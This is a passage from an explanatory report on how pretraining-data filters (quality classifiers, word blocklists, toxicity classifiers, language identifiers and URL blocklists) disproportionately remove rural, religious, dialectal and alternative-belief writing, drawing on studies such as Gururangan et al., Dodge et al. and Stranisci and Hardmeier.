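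The other cause is the language identification software. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, which recognises about 1,900 languages. For many of these, the Bible was the only clean text available to train it. An identifier trained only on scripture in a language will presumably recognise that language best in scripture, and may miss a shopkeeper's post or a football report.

Later steps could reinforce this. The team set the limits for several of their rules separately for each language, by measuring Wikipedia or, where a language has no Wikipedia, the text that trained GlotLID. For one group of rules, they set each limit to exclude the most extreme 10% of that sample. For some small languages the sample is mostly biblical, so the rules have the unintended effect of requiring ordinary writing to resemble biblical prose.

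The effect on a model is easiest to see in machine translation, where researchers have long relied on scripture. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) describes a system for Tangkhul, a language of northeast India. The first 31,094 rows of its training data are Bible verses, one per row, followed by stories and conversation. According to the paper, Bible translations are a last resort for languages with little other text, and their vocabulary, tone and sentence structure differ greatly from those of everyday speech or news.

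Testing can hide the weakness. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of translation for Guinea-Bissau Creole, points out that several earlier projects, including one covering more than 1,000 languages, trained on parts of the Bible and then tested on other parts. A good score on such a test shows that a system can translate more of the Bible, but it is weak evidence that the system could translate a clinic's leaflet.

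A language can have plenty of scripture online while its speakers' own religious life is poorly represented. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) warns that religious translations can introduce bias when the religion is not the main one among speakers, since the text may not match their norms. One example is JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications in more than 300 languages. Its articles cover many everyday subjects, but all come from one religious organisation, and some sentence completions from a model trained on such data suggested that it had learned little beyond religious language. If a mostly Muslim people's language reached the web through a missionary translation, nearly all of the corpus may be religious text, yet include none of their own sermons, prayers and stories.

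## Do filters disfavour rural and less educated writers?

At least one influential filter modestly disfavours rural and less educated writers. When researchers rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier and ran it on student newspapers from across the United States, those from rural, poorer and less educated places scored lower. The reason is less clear, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the classifiers developers use now.

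### The school-newspaper study

A web page rarely shows where its author lives. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, therefore used high-school newspapers, which have a known address and cover similar topics everywhere, such as sport, school events and student opinion. They collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 American schools that used the same website template. They kept only high schools with at least 100 articles, and only articles from 2010 to 2019, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools in 552 counties.

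To score the articles, they followed OpenAI's published description of its filter and trained a classifier on single words and pairs of words. The examples of good text were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-3's collection of pages linked from Reddit. The contrasting examples were 240 million words of Common Crawl from September 2019. The classifier correctly identified which of the two groups new text came from 91.7% of the time.

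The team then took each school's size, type and student-teacher ratio from a federal education database. They used census data for the median home value and the percentage of adults with a college degree in the school's ZIP code (postal district), and for the percentage of people living in rural areas in its county. After dropping schools with missing data and those in ZIP codes where the median home value was $1 million or more, they had 968 schools. They averaged the scores of each school's articles and used regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

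The table gives the effects in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The two right-hand columns come from checks in which the team added further features.

| | Main regression | Students' race added | Republican vote added |
|---|---|---|---|
| County all rural instead of all urban | −6.9 | −7.3 | −2.1 (not significant) |
| All adults with degrees instead of none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Home values doubled | +1.0 | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
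| Number of students doubled | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| County all Republican instead of none | | | −11.4 |
| Variation explained | 14.0% | 15.2% | 16.4% |

Each effect is small, but they tend to occur together. Take a public school of 250 students in an entirely rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. Compare it with a public school of 2,000 in an entirely urban county, where homes cost $400,000 and 60% have degrees. If both have 16 students per teacher, the main regression predicts average scores of about 22 and 35. Under GPT-3's rule for keeping pages, an article scoring 0.22 is about half as likely to survive as one scoring 0.35. (Both chances are around 1% or less, and a newspaper's real losses would depend on how its articles' scores spread around the average.)

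In the right-hand column, which adds each county's Republican vote in the 2016 presidential election, the rural effect shrinks by more than two thirds and could be due to chance. Rural counties vote Republican so heavily that the regression cannot separate the two effects well. Gururangan and colleagues preferred the version without the vote because they thought wealth and geography were more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' politics. That choice is reasonable, but the data do not require it. The evidence for an effect of local education is stronger, since the effect stays significant in all three versions.

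The study measures education among people living near the schools, while the writers themselves are all high-school students. It includes no adult writers who left school early. It also leaves out schools without a website, which are probably among the poorest, and the features together explain only about a seventh of the variation between schools.

### Subject and style

Students in different places may write about different things, and the classifier's scores depend heavily on subject. To compare articles of one kind, Gururangan and colleagues ran a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, which they sorted into ten topics by vocabulary. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces about Christmas, dresses and holidays scored 6 points lower than those about food.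 Articles twice as long scored 9 points higher, and those using "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

These effects are much larger than those of place. If a newspaper moved a fifth of its opinion pieces from food to the election, their average score would rise by about 7 points, as much as the difference between an entirely rural and an entirely urban county. The team never put topic, style and place into the same regression, so the rural gap could come from what students choose to write about, how they write, or both. The filter removes more of their work either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Choosing the highest-scoring pages within each topic would help a newspaper that covers subjects the filter scores low, but would do little for one whose prose scores badly on every subject.

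An experiment with exam essays gives some evidence that subject affects the classifier's scores more than writing skill does. Researchers ran the classifier on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Each essay answered one of eight prompts and had been graded by human examiners. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with those grades (0.12) but varied widely by prompt. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel in a guided group, which tended to draw on personal experience, averaged 0.05. English learners are not a substitute for rural Americans, but if the prompt affects scores this much, a low score is poor evidence that someone writes badly.

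### Scores and human judgements of quality

The lower scores for rural newspapers are harder to defend because the score does not seem to track accuracy or literary merit. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with those of 7,700 articles from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference. An article falsely reporting that Germany was starving its unvaccinated residents scored 0.93, while a student newspaper's interview with a graduating senior scored 0.001.

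Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, nonfiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

### Occupation and prestige

*AboutMe*, which matched websites to their owners' descriptions of themselves, compared each occupation's average filter score with ratings of its prestige from an earlier survey. More prestigious occupations tended to score higher under all five quality filters that give scores, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. These relationships are real but weak, since prestige accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation between occupations. Pay correlated significantly only with the Wikipedia perplexity filter and the Gopher rules (both 0.21).

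*AboutMe* removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages under a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. Quilters lost 25% of their pages, crafters 24%, knitters 19%, and people who called themselves "mommy" 21%. The same classifier scored historians and mayors highly. Under the reconstruction of GPT-3's filter, however, the heaviest losses fell on home inspectors (33%) and estate agents (24%), which looks more like a penalty on commercial pages than on low-status work. Farmers appear on none of the published lists of roles that gained or lost most.

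Using trade vocabulary can widen these gaps. For most of the filters, the team found that high-scoring occupations scored even higher on pages with more of their own vocabulary, while the scores of the lowest-scoring occupations stayed the same or fell. A quilter who writes about batting and bindings may therefore score lower than one who writes about a trip to London.

Individuals' pages generally scored higher than organisations', which suggests that filters do not simply reward professional polish. The team had expected organisations, with their editors and budgets, to score higher. Keeping the top tenth of pages under the GPT-3 reconstruction retained 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations', raising individuals' share from 25% to 37%. Part of the reason is that businesses publish many product lists, but individuals also scored higher within most topics under every filter that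 gives scores except the classifier trained on Wikipedia's citations. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

That result is encouraging for amateur writers in general, but less so for rural or poorly educated ones, because the individuals in this sample work mostly in creative and media jobs. A page's subject also affected its score more than whether it came from an individual. Under the GPT-3 reconstruction, coming from an individual raised a page's score by 0.12 standard deviations, while the gap between the news cluster and the cluster about homes and families was 0.91.

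The evidence that filters favour rich countries is weaker. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists quality filtering among several steps that tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western nations. *AboutMe* tested for a link between a country's economic output and its filter scores, and found weak correlations for three filters, all of which disappeared when China was excluded. Filters may still disadvantage poor people within a country, as the school newspapers suggest.

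### Wikipedia's urban skew

A classifier trained to recognise "good" text favours writing like that of the people who wrote its examples. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas and that it covers those areas less thoroughly. The Reddit-linked pages have a similar slant. In OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the most common sources are the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*.

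The most detailed figures for Wikipedia are ten years old. In *Not at Home on the Range*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016) matched 218,709 English articles about places to counties in the mainland United States. They traced who wrote each word of the current text, and counted editors as locally focused if at least 10% of their edits about places were about the article's county.

| | Most urban counties | Most rural counties |
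|---|---|---|
| Text by locally focused editors | 37.6% | 4% |
| Text by bots and batch-editing tools (median) | 4.5% | 23.4% |
| Residents per article | 2,238 | 467 |

In a sample of rural articles, rich local information, such as history and culture, made up 61% of what locally focused editors added, compared with 24% for other human editors. Rural places have few such editors because, as the last row of the table shows, rural counties have more articles per resident than cities do, so each article has fewer local people who might improve it. Software fills the gap with sentences built from census tables, giving the numbers of people, households and families in a town. The quality grades that Wikipedia volunteers give articles reflect this. An increase of 31 percentage points in the urban share of a county's population was associated with a 48% increase in the proportion of articles good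 enough to be useful to a casual reader, or 41% after Johnson and colleagues allowed for income, age, race, politics and occupation.

When these articles become examples of good text, the classifier learns which words are more common in them than on the ordinary web. In articles about small towns, those words come disproportionately from the census. A resident's account of the livestock auction uses few of them, even if Wikipedia has an article on the town. Wikipedia's skew could plausibly lower the scores of rural newspapers in this way, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test this by retraining the classifier with more rural writing among its examples.

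Johnson and colleagues also found that articles about more Democratic counties were better, even with the urban population held constant. The Republican vote in the school-newspaper regression may therefore reflect how well the reference corpus covers a place, as well as parents' opinions.

### The lack of tests on newer classifiers

GPT-3's filter dates from 2020, and there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers on rural writing. There are reasons to expect different results from these classifiers, since neither was trained on Wikipedia or news sites. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, so it might rate a farm adviser's guide to soil testing above a diary of the lambing season. DCLM's classifier sharply reduces the share of organisations' news, so it might score a village newsletter low and a farmer's forum post high. These are guesses based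 on the formats that the classifiers keep, and running both classifiers on the school newspapers would give better evidence.

The closest recent study, *Data Caricatures* (2025), examines how 16 automated filters treat African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. It tests the filters on web documents with a high estimated probability of being in that variety and an equal number in a variety associated with white speakers, as well as on tweets, hip hop lyrics and dialogue. The same design could work for rural writing if researchers could reliably identify it. Plenty of rural people write standard English, so vocabulary alone would be a poor guide, and researchers would need something like the school newspapers' addresses.

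### What models know about rural places

A few studies have measured models' knowledge of particular places, but none compares a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. A gap in that knowledge could therefore just as easily come from how little people had written about a place as from filtering.

The starkest rural gap appeared in an early test of ChatGPT. Virginia Tech's *Researchers use environmental justice questions to reveal geographic biases in ChatGPT* (2023) describes how the model was asked, county by county, about environmental justice (the fair distribution of pollution and other hazards). ChatGPT gave local information for only 515 counties, or 17%. In rural states such as Idaho and New Hampshire, more than 90% of people lived in counties for which it gave none, compared with fewer than 1% in California and Delaware. Current models are far more capable,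 and rural counties may have few local documents on this subject.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) is a much broader test, with 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. Some questions are about statistics, such as the percentage of cropland that farmers fertilised, and an answer counts as correct only if it is within 2% of the true figure. Others come from local news and Reddit forums. Among 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the highest scores were 56.8% on the news and forum questions and 15.5% on the numerical questions. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the news and forum questions from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%.

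The headline scores combine urban, suburban and rural counties, so they do not show whether there is a rural gap. Such a gap is also hard to measure because rural counties supply few of the test's news and forum questions. Gao and colleagues drew the statistical questions from 60 counties of each type, which gives 2,040 questions per type. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 4,783 news and forum questions about urban counties and only 1,753 about rural ones, or 20% of all such questions. Counties without a newspaper or a busy forum yield few questions, and a model is likely to have learned least about those counties.

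Legal questions raise a similar concern. *Place Matters* (2025) reports that how often models invent facts about the law varies systematically from place to place. It suggests that models may invent facts more often about small jurisdictions because people publish less about their laws, but this is a conjecture.

Models can also give poor answers about cities, so poor answers about the countryside would not by themselves prove a rural disadvantage. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) checked the venues that models named in neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco against a database of real ones. On average, 31.1% of the named venues matched no real local establishment. The models never named 94.2% of the real venues, even across 320 different user profiles in each neighbourhood.

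## What do word blocklists and toxicity filters do to text that mentions religion?

Developers also filter web text to keep pornography, abuse and hatred out of a model's training data, and these filters can remove harmless writing about religion. Word blocklists, the older tool, removed some of this writing, though they were more likely to remove pages about sexual minorities than pages about Christians, Jews or Muslims. In a recent comparison, toxicity classifiers removed less text than C4's blocklist, but the results aren't broken down by religion.

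### C4's word blocklist

The best-documented case is C4, a dataset that Google researchers built from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot to train a model called T5. One of their rules discarded any page containing even one word from a list made by Shutterstock, a stock photo company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used the list to keep unwelcome words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Its test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test makes sense for search suggestions, but it is a poor way to filter training data because a word that makes a bad suggestion can be appropriate in a medical leaflet or a Bible.

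In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published C4 both with and without its word blocklist, so comparing the two versions shows what text the blocklist removed.

| | Without the word list | With it | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. Long pages are more exposed because every extra word is another chance to match. If each word has a small chance *p* of being on the list, then

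chance that a page of *n* words passes = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one word in 10,000 is on the blocklist, a 400-word parish notice has a 96% chance of containing no listed words and passing, while a 4,000-word sermon has a 67% chance. Listed words are spread less evenly in real pages, since pornography contains many and most sermons contain none. But most of the model-based filters in *AboutMe* favoured longer pages, so a long sermon could do well under one of those and fail the blocklist.

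Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but there were also clusters on medicine, law, video games, infant care and religion. The list therefore removed enough religious pages to form a cluster, but the paper does not give the cluster's size or the fraction of all religious pages that were removed.

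The team also measured how closely removal was associated with mentions of 22 identities. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for this purpose is

PMI = log(removal rate of pages mentioning the group / removal rate of all pages).

A value of zero means that pages mentioning the group disappeared at the average rate, and higher values mean that they disappeared more often. The paper presents the values as a chart, which gives this order:

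| Term | Rank out of 22 (1 = weakest link with removal) |
|---|---|
| Christian | 4 |
| Jewish, Jew | 7 |
| Muslim | 8 |
| Man | 9 |
| Woman | 12 |
| Bisexual | 18 |
| Homosexual | 19 |
| Gay | 21 |
| Lesbian | 22 |

All three religious terms rank below "man". The ranking reflects which other words tend to appear on the same page, not how the public regards each group. "Heterosexual" ranks 20th, next to "gay", while "straight", which often has nothing to do with sexuality, ranks 3rd. Pages using the words at the top of the range were often pornographic, but in the samples the team read, 22% of pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

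### A verse that fails the list

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran the Shutterstock list on pages from a 2024 crawl. One of the five words that matched most often was "ass", which means a donkey in the King James Bible.

C4's word blocklist would have removed a page containing only the King James text of *Exodus 20:13-17*, the last five of the Ten Commandments, because the final commandment forbids a man to covet his neighbour's ox or "his ass". The page would have passed C4's rules on sentence count, punctuation and line length, assuming that the language identifier accepted "thou shalt" as English. Those rules required at least five sentences, and the passage has exactly five, each ending in a full stop and longer than the three-word minimum for a line.

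The same word appears in the story of Balaam in Numbers 22 and in the prophecy of a king "riding upon an ass" in Zechariah 9:9, which Christians read on Palm Sunday. The filter would also have removed any sermon that quoted either passage in the King James wording, however long it was. A model trained only on C4 would have had no examples of the tenth commandment in the wording that English-speaking Protestants learned for three centuries.

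Most modern translations say "donkey" and would pass, so this loss depends on which Bible a community uses. It affects churches that read only the King James Version, including many independent Baptist ones, and anyone who quotes older religious books. Other lists can catch modern translations too. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested a list adapted from HateBase, a hate speech database, and its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". Many modern versions of Galatians 3:28 say "neither slave nor free", where the King James Version has "neither bond nor free".

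These examples prove that the list could remove scripture, but not how much it removed. The Bible is on thousands of websites in dozens of translations, so a model could easily learn the content of Exodus from pages that passed the filter. Commentary and preaching are harder to replace, because each sermon may exist on only one page.

### How a group's name raises a toxicity score

A toxicity classifier can in principle tell whether "ass" means a donkey or an insult, but a simple one can learn to treat the name of a religious group as a sign of abuse. Developers train these classifiers on comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. The classifier used to filter the Dolma corpus, for example, learned from comments released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Some religious groups attract a lot of abuse online, so their names can be more common in the abusive comments than in the harmless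 ones.

Invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that 10% of the training comments are abusive, and that the word "Muslim" appears in 2% of the abusive comments and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Before the classifier sees any words, the odds of abuse are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule,

odds given the word = odds before × (frequency in abusive comments / frequency in harmless ones) = 1/9 × 4 = 4/9.

The neutral word "Muslim" raises the estimated probability of abuse from 10% to 31%. Suppose "Jewish" raises the odds by the same factor and the classifier treats words as independent evidence. A text naming both groups then has odds of abuse of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. With a cutoff at 50%, an announcement of a shared supper for Muslim and Jewish neighbours could fail the filter. Words such as "supper" and "neighbours" would lower the score, so the texts most at risk are short ones that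 contain little apart from the groups' names.

A toxicity classifier trained on online comments may also misjudge sermons, because "hell" and "damned" are mostly swear words in comments and rarely theological terms. A larger model that processes whole sentences should make fewer such mistakes, but it would cost more to run.

Moderation services, which screen what people write to a chatbot or what it generates, show a related bias. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested several and found that they wrongly blocked speech about identity groups more often than other speech. These errors can affect religious users even if pretraining filters removed nothing.

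To compare how a toxicity classifier treats different religions, an auditor needs its false positive rate for each one, which is the share of harmless texts mentioning that religion that it flags. A classifier's overall accuracy can hide large differences in this rate, because comments that mention any one religion are a small part of the test data. The amount of text a corpus loses also depends on the cutoff and on whether the developer removes only the flagged sentence or the whole page.

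### Seven filters compared

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same web text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used software to find people's names in these pages and match them to a database, derived mainly from Wikidata, that lists the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and members of minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The figures are the percentages of mentions that each filter removed.

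| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia-based quality classifier | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
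| Reddit-link quality classifier | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

In most cases, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women's names more often than men's. Pornography partly explains this, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose names they removed was pornographic actor. The two quality classifiers removed men's names more often.

The study does not break down its results by religion, and its method would be poorly suited to doing so. It covers only people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, which includes popes and televangelists but few parish priests or village imams. It also measures text about people rather than text they wrote.

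Each toxicity classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, while the quality classifiers removed between 11% and 45%. If Dolma's toxicity classifier removed text about some religion at ten times the 0.3% rate for Western men, the loss would be 3%, still well below the lowest rate for either quality classifier. A toxicity classifier could therefore be badly biased against a religion and still remove far less text about it than an ordinary quality filter.

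These percentages understate the effect of a page-level rule, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences. C4 discarded a whole page if it contained one listed word, and a long page has many sentences that might trigger a filter.

The three toxicity classifiers also flag different sentences. Perspective, a service from Google, flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A religious page that one developer's filter rejects may well pass another's, and the error rate of one classifier does little to predict that of another.

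A developer cannot rely on a quality classifier to remove the text that the other filters flag as harmful. The Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the flagged ones. The one based on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences but 31% of the flagged ones.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

The clearest evidence that filters penalise a community's way of writing concerns African American Language rather than religion. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed 42% of pages whose most likely dialect was African American and 32% of those whose most likely dialect was Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. Counts in *Data Caricatures* for the same two versions of C4 imply a 37% loss for African American Language, which is close enough to support the 42% figure.

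In the study's web test of newer filters, 13 of the 16 gave lower scores to African American Language than to white-aligned English. Those 13 include a language identifier and Dolma's toxicity filter, the only toxicity filter tested. Two of the three exceptions are quality classifiers whose examples of good text came from Wikipedia.

That last result is surprising, since Wikipedia contains very little African American Language. It shows that the two kinds of filter can rate the same page differently. A toxicity classifier penalizes a page for words that often appear in abuse, even if a community uses them casually or affectionately, while a quality classifier penalizes it for being unlike the reference corpus. Religious text could likewise pass a Wikipedia-based filter because it is in full sentences, and then fail a toxicity filter because it mentions hell.

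The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it appears. The web test used pages to which a dialect classifier gave at least an 80% probability of being African American Language. When native speakers read C4 pages that had scored that highly, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a good filter should reject. The classifier also picked out a passage about Yahweh in Hawaiian Creole, apparently from a Bible translation. The pages classified as African American Language in the test were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens compared with 785, which could have lowered their scores under filters that favour length.

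A second test avoids most of these problems because it used texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics and tweets, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. Filters can therefore treat the same dialect differently depending on the genre. If this is also true of religious text, a transcribed sermon from a Black church might score higher than posts by members of its congregation, but nobody has tested this.

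In the paper's counts, pages labelled as African American Language make up 0.11% of C4 without the word list and about 0.08% with it, an amplification ratio of roughly 0.7. They make up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a ratio of about 0.03. A classifier that scores pages only for educational value therefore reduced this group's share much more than a list of obscenities did. The same classifier raises religion's share, so a filter's effect on one community does not predict its effect on another.

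### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter out abuse. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Nearly a third of the pages that C4's blocklist removed were in clusters of largely sexual content, and few parents or schools would want a model trained on them.

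Hostile text about a group may also teach a model to associate that group with bad things. Dodge and colleagues gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that forced a choice between members of two ethnic groups, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. Nothing in the questions supported either answer. The model favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0%.

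They then looked for the same pattern in C4. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of the positive and negative words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* (74.0% and 69.5%), and there was almost no gap in those from Al Jazeera (42.5% and 42.8%). This is a correlation, and it concerns ethnic labels more than religious ones, but it fits the developers' worry that a model picks up the tone of its training text about a people. That worry applies as much to Muslims or Jews as to Arabs.

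The same experiment shows the limits of word lists, because the team measured this gap in the version of C4 that had already passed the blocklist. People can write with contempt about Arabs or Muslims without using an obscenity, and a list of obscenities will not find such text. It also misses deliberate misspellings, so disguised obscenities got through a filter that removed a verse of Exodus. In *Data Caricatures*, annotators judged 28.9% of the African American Language texts left in C4 unsuitable for a model to generate, although they agreed poorly with one another. Many of these texts contained listed words with asterisks or altered spelling.

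Toxicity classifiers are better than word blocklists for removing toxic text, but Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier research in which models trained without such text became worse at recognising it. This could matter to religious groups that want a model to detect abuse against them.

Several developers have continued to use such classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports published up to 2024, and list Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning among the models whose makers used one on their pretraining data. The makers of Falcon used URL blocklists instead, and some lists of that kind have a category for sects. The developer of JoyAI-LLM Flash, a 2026 model, used a classifier for content that its policy prohibits. The reports for ten entries in the review, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and Claude, mention no filter for harmful text, though their developers may have used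 one.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in this kind of filtering and now rely more on post-training to prevent harmful answers. They report that Meta's developers detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it, and used the labels later in development. Under that approach, a mistaken toxicity score does not by itself remove a religious page from the corpus.

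## What happens to occult, alternative and conspiracist pages?

No published audit appears to directly measure how filters affect writing by occultists, alternative healers or conspiracy believers. The closest recent one, by Stranisci and Hardmeier, compares people by gender and origin. The search terms for its review of developers' reports included "toxic", "hate" and "stereotype" but nothing about false claims. The indirect evidence is thin. Language identification and rule-based checks keep some of these writers' pages at above-average rates, and the best-known blocklist of sects and astrology sites is too short to remove much. Quality classifiers could have a much larger effect, but nobody seems to have tested them on such pages.

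### Self-described witches, psychics and healers

Four of the roles that people claim on their "about" pages in *AboutMe* have some connection with alternative belief: witch, psychic, hypnotherapist and naturopath (a healer who prefers natural remedies to conventional drugs). They appear in the published lists for only three filters: the language identifiers langdetect and CLD3, and the Gopher rules.

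| Role | Filter | Pages kept | All individuals | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witch | langdetect, mild test | 96% | 92% | 91% |
| Naturopath | langdetect, mild test | 95% | 92% | 91% |
| Hypnotherapist | CLD3, strict test | 25% | 12% | 11% |
| Psychic | CLD3, strict test | 23% | 12% | 11% |
| Hypnotherapist | Gopher rules | 84% | 74% | 72% |

Each role has between about 1,400 and 5,500 sites, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But none of these filters evaluates a page's claims. Counsellors and psychotherapists did about as well as hypnotherapists under both CLD3 and the Gopher rules, probably because all three write to prospective clients in ordinary sentences.

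The CLD3 figures also have little practical importance. The strict test required a nearly perfect score, while the multilingual version of C4 used a cutoff of 0.70, which at least 90% of the pages would pass. The langdetect test is closer to real use, since C4 required a score of 0.99 from the same program.

None of the four roles is among the ten most kept or ten most removed under any quality classifier or the Wikipedia perplexity filter. This rules out only extreme results. In the mild test, witches could have lost up to about 19% of their pages under the reconstruction of GPT-3's classifier without ranking among the ten most removed roles, while individuals in general lost 9%. Under the classifier trained on Wikipedia, witches could have lost up to about 17%, compared with 8% for individuals in general.

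One result hints that the Wikipedia classifier gives such pages low scores. The cluster whose most typical words were "life", "yoga" and "help", which may include many alternative healers, scored 0.447 standard deviations below the art-gallery cluster, one of the five largest deficits of any topic. But art galleries score unusually high on this classifier, and all the variables together explained less than 4% of the variation in its scores. In the strict fastText test, the same cluster's share of the corpus rose from 2.3% to 4.2%.

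WebOrganizer's topic labels are too broad to show what happens to these pages. They put spirituality under religion, so the rise in religion's share under the FineWeb-Edu classifier could hide a loss of pages on tarot or chakras. A naturopath's page would probably be labelled as health, like a hospital leaflet, and a page about a secret world government as politics. *AboutMe* doesn't show what happens to conspiracy believers' pages either, because its lists include no such role and few people would introduce themselves as conspiracy theorists.

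### Sects and astrology on the Toulouse blocklist

A person or a program has to add each site to a URL blocklist, so the list's categories show what its makers set out to identify. Several corpora use UT1, a collection of blocklists that Fabrice Prigent maintains at Toulouse Capitole University in France. It was not made for language models. Bonnetain (2005), in *Réunion du 28 novembre 2005*, records a talk in which Prigent traced the university's filtering to 1997, when nearly 30% of the traffic on its slow internet connection went to sites it considered unsuitable. His other reasons for filtering included legal duties, the protection of students under 18, and productivity.

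UT1 does have categories for sects and astrology. Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists* reproduces the documentation of a copy from October 2024, which gives the size of each list:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Adult | 4,642,992 |
| Press | 4,574 |
| Fake news | 1,085 |
| Sect | 145 |
| Dangerous material (such as bomb-making) | 50 |
| Astrology | 29 |
| Cooking | 28 |
| Religious associations | 1 |

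The French word *secte* roughly means "cult". In a file stored in April 2026, OpenWrt, a project that makes router software, still listed the sect, astrology, fake news and religious association categories.

Anyone can look up which groups are on the sect list, but it is unclear how a site gets onto that list or the astrology list. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) says that both people and robots contribute to UT1, and that the robots use search engines and explore addresses already on the lists. Prigent updates the lists two or three times a week. Prigent's documentation (2020) gives the sources of the adult list, including a robot, outside databases and personal additions, and notes that "mistakes may exist". It gives no criteria for sects or astrology, and the later documentation describes the sect category only as "Sect".

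A site can be listed in UT1 without having been judged harmful. The collection also has categories for banks, sports and sites suitable for young children, so that a school or office can choose which subjects to block or allow. According to Bonnetain, the university itself did not use every list it maintained.

The sect and astrology lists are also very short, with 174 entries between them. If each entry were a site with 1,000 pages, blocking them all would remove about 0.006% of a Common Crawl snapshot of 3 billion pages. That would hardly change the corpus, but it could remove nearly everything a small group has published about itself.

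### Which corpora block these sites?

Developers who name the UT1 categories they used seem not to have filtered out sects and astrology. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists ten categories, including adult, phishing, gambling, dating, online chat, and hate and racism, but not sects, astrology or fake news. The makers of OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus, used UT1 as a starting point for identifying adult pages. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages whose developers label pages with UT1's categories and add a "religious" category of their own. They remove no pages based on these labels, mainly because UT1 wrongly lists some sites.

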